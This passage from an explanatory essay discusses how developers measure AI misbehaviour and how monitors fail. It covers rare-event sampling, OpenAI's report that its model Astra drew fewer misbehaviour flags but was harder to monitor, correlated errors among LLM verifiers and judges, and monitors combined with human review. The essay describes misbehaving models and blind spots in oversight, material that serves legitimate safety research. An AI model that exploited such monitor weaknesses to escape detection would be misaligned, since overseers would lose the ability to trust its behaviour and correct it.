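Finding out how often a model misbehaves requires collecting many runs, because even full access to one run's activations won't reveal the rate. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 300 runs, but one that occurs once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 for the same chance. OpenAI compared its models in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower count could mean that Astra misbehaves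 less or that its misbehaviour is harder to spot. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but the second may also contribute, since the company found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

A model's predictions of its own tendencies could help testers decide where to look, but testers still need to count how often the behaviour occurs, because models' ability to predict their short answers has not extended to long ones.

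### Second opinions that repeat the first mistake

Several checks by the same model, or by similar ones, tend to miss the same errors, so adding checks helps less than it would if they were independent. Five independent checks that each miss 30 per cent of errors should together miss only about 0.24 per cent.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out what follows. Suppose a system returns an answer only if $k$ checks all accept it, and the checks never reject a correct answer. Let $p_0$ be the share of answers that are correct at the start. Each wrong answer has its own chance $\alpha$ of fooling a check. The share of returned answers that are correct is

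$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the average of $\alpha^k$ over all the wrong answers. If every wrong answer has the same $\alpha$, the average shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. If some wrong answers are much better at fooling the checks than others, they are the ones that survive the early checks, so the later checks achieve less.

In Han's example, half the answers start out correct, a check catches 70 per cent of errors on average, and the verdicts of two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

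| Number of checks | Correct if the checks are independent | Correct if they are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

If a tenth of the wrong answers pass every check, $m_k$ can't fall below 0.1, and the share of correct answers can't exceed $0.5/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 91 per cent, however many checks there are. *Grading the Graders* (2026) similarly argues that a verifier can't detect its own blind spots in general, and that neither more data nor more frequent sampling removes them. Han also shows that if the checks sometimes reject correct answers, adding more checks can eventually make the results worse.

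Han chose the correlation of 0.3 for illustration, but measurements suggest that it isn't too high. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

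$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

When all nine models on the panel agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. The human judges were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8 per cent of the panel's shortfall.

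Studies of other tasks found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so this similarity may grow as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, although those figures come from earlier research on other questions.

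The majority answer among several models can be easy to measure and still be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Counting votes sometimes failed to identify the right answer even when at least one model had given it.

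Using a model from another family helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But the company that made a model may not be the best guide to how different it is. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers together, which works better when the answers follow similar patterns. On separate tests, the least similar pairs had about half as much correlated failure, after correction for chance, as the most similar pairs. The least similar pairs still made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, and the overall association between similarity and correlated failure was modest.

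### What an outside observer gains

An outside observer avoids the paradoxes of self-reference. It can record that a display reads "no", or predict what the contrarian lamp will do, without affecting the result. It loses this advantage if the system can read its verdicts, because they may then change the behaviour they describe, as a traffic forecast can change traffic. The theorem by Fields, Glazebrook and Levin also applies to observers outside a system as much as to those inside it. Outsiders generally can't examine the internals of proprietary models either, which is partly why Tieman and Markou worked from the models' text.

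An outside monitor may also have less knowledge than the system it monitors. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marked another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A model that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake.

OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools and says this adds "significant compute cost". It treats the monitoring as an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on training the model to behave well.

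Combined schemes try to make a self-monitor that uses little compute more useful by tying its verdict to evidence that its own judgement can't easily distort. For code, this can be as simple as running the tests. Jin and colleagues designed a scheme for medical images that uses the same model throughout. Suppose the model has accepted the answer "left lung". A second copy, given the image but not this answer, produces "right lung". The scheme turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on, and a new copy answers it from the image without being shown either proposal. The original answer stands only if the new copy's answer supports it.

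The scheme reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that kept the proposed answer hidden. In an earlier test of the idea, the check caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also rejected 12.1 per cent of the correct ones. The check in that test could help only when the second attempt differed from the first, and the models often repeated their errors.

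A developer could also combine the monitor in the second column of the first table with human checks. People would read the 787 runs that raised an alarm, which would leave 36 faults among the 9,213 that didn't. Reading a random 1,000 of these silent runs should find about four faults. If it found 20, faults would have to be more common, or harder for the monitor to detect, than the developer had assumed.
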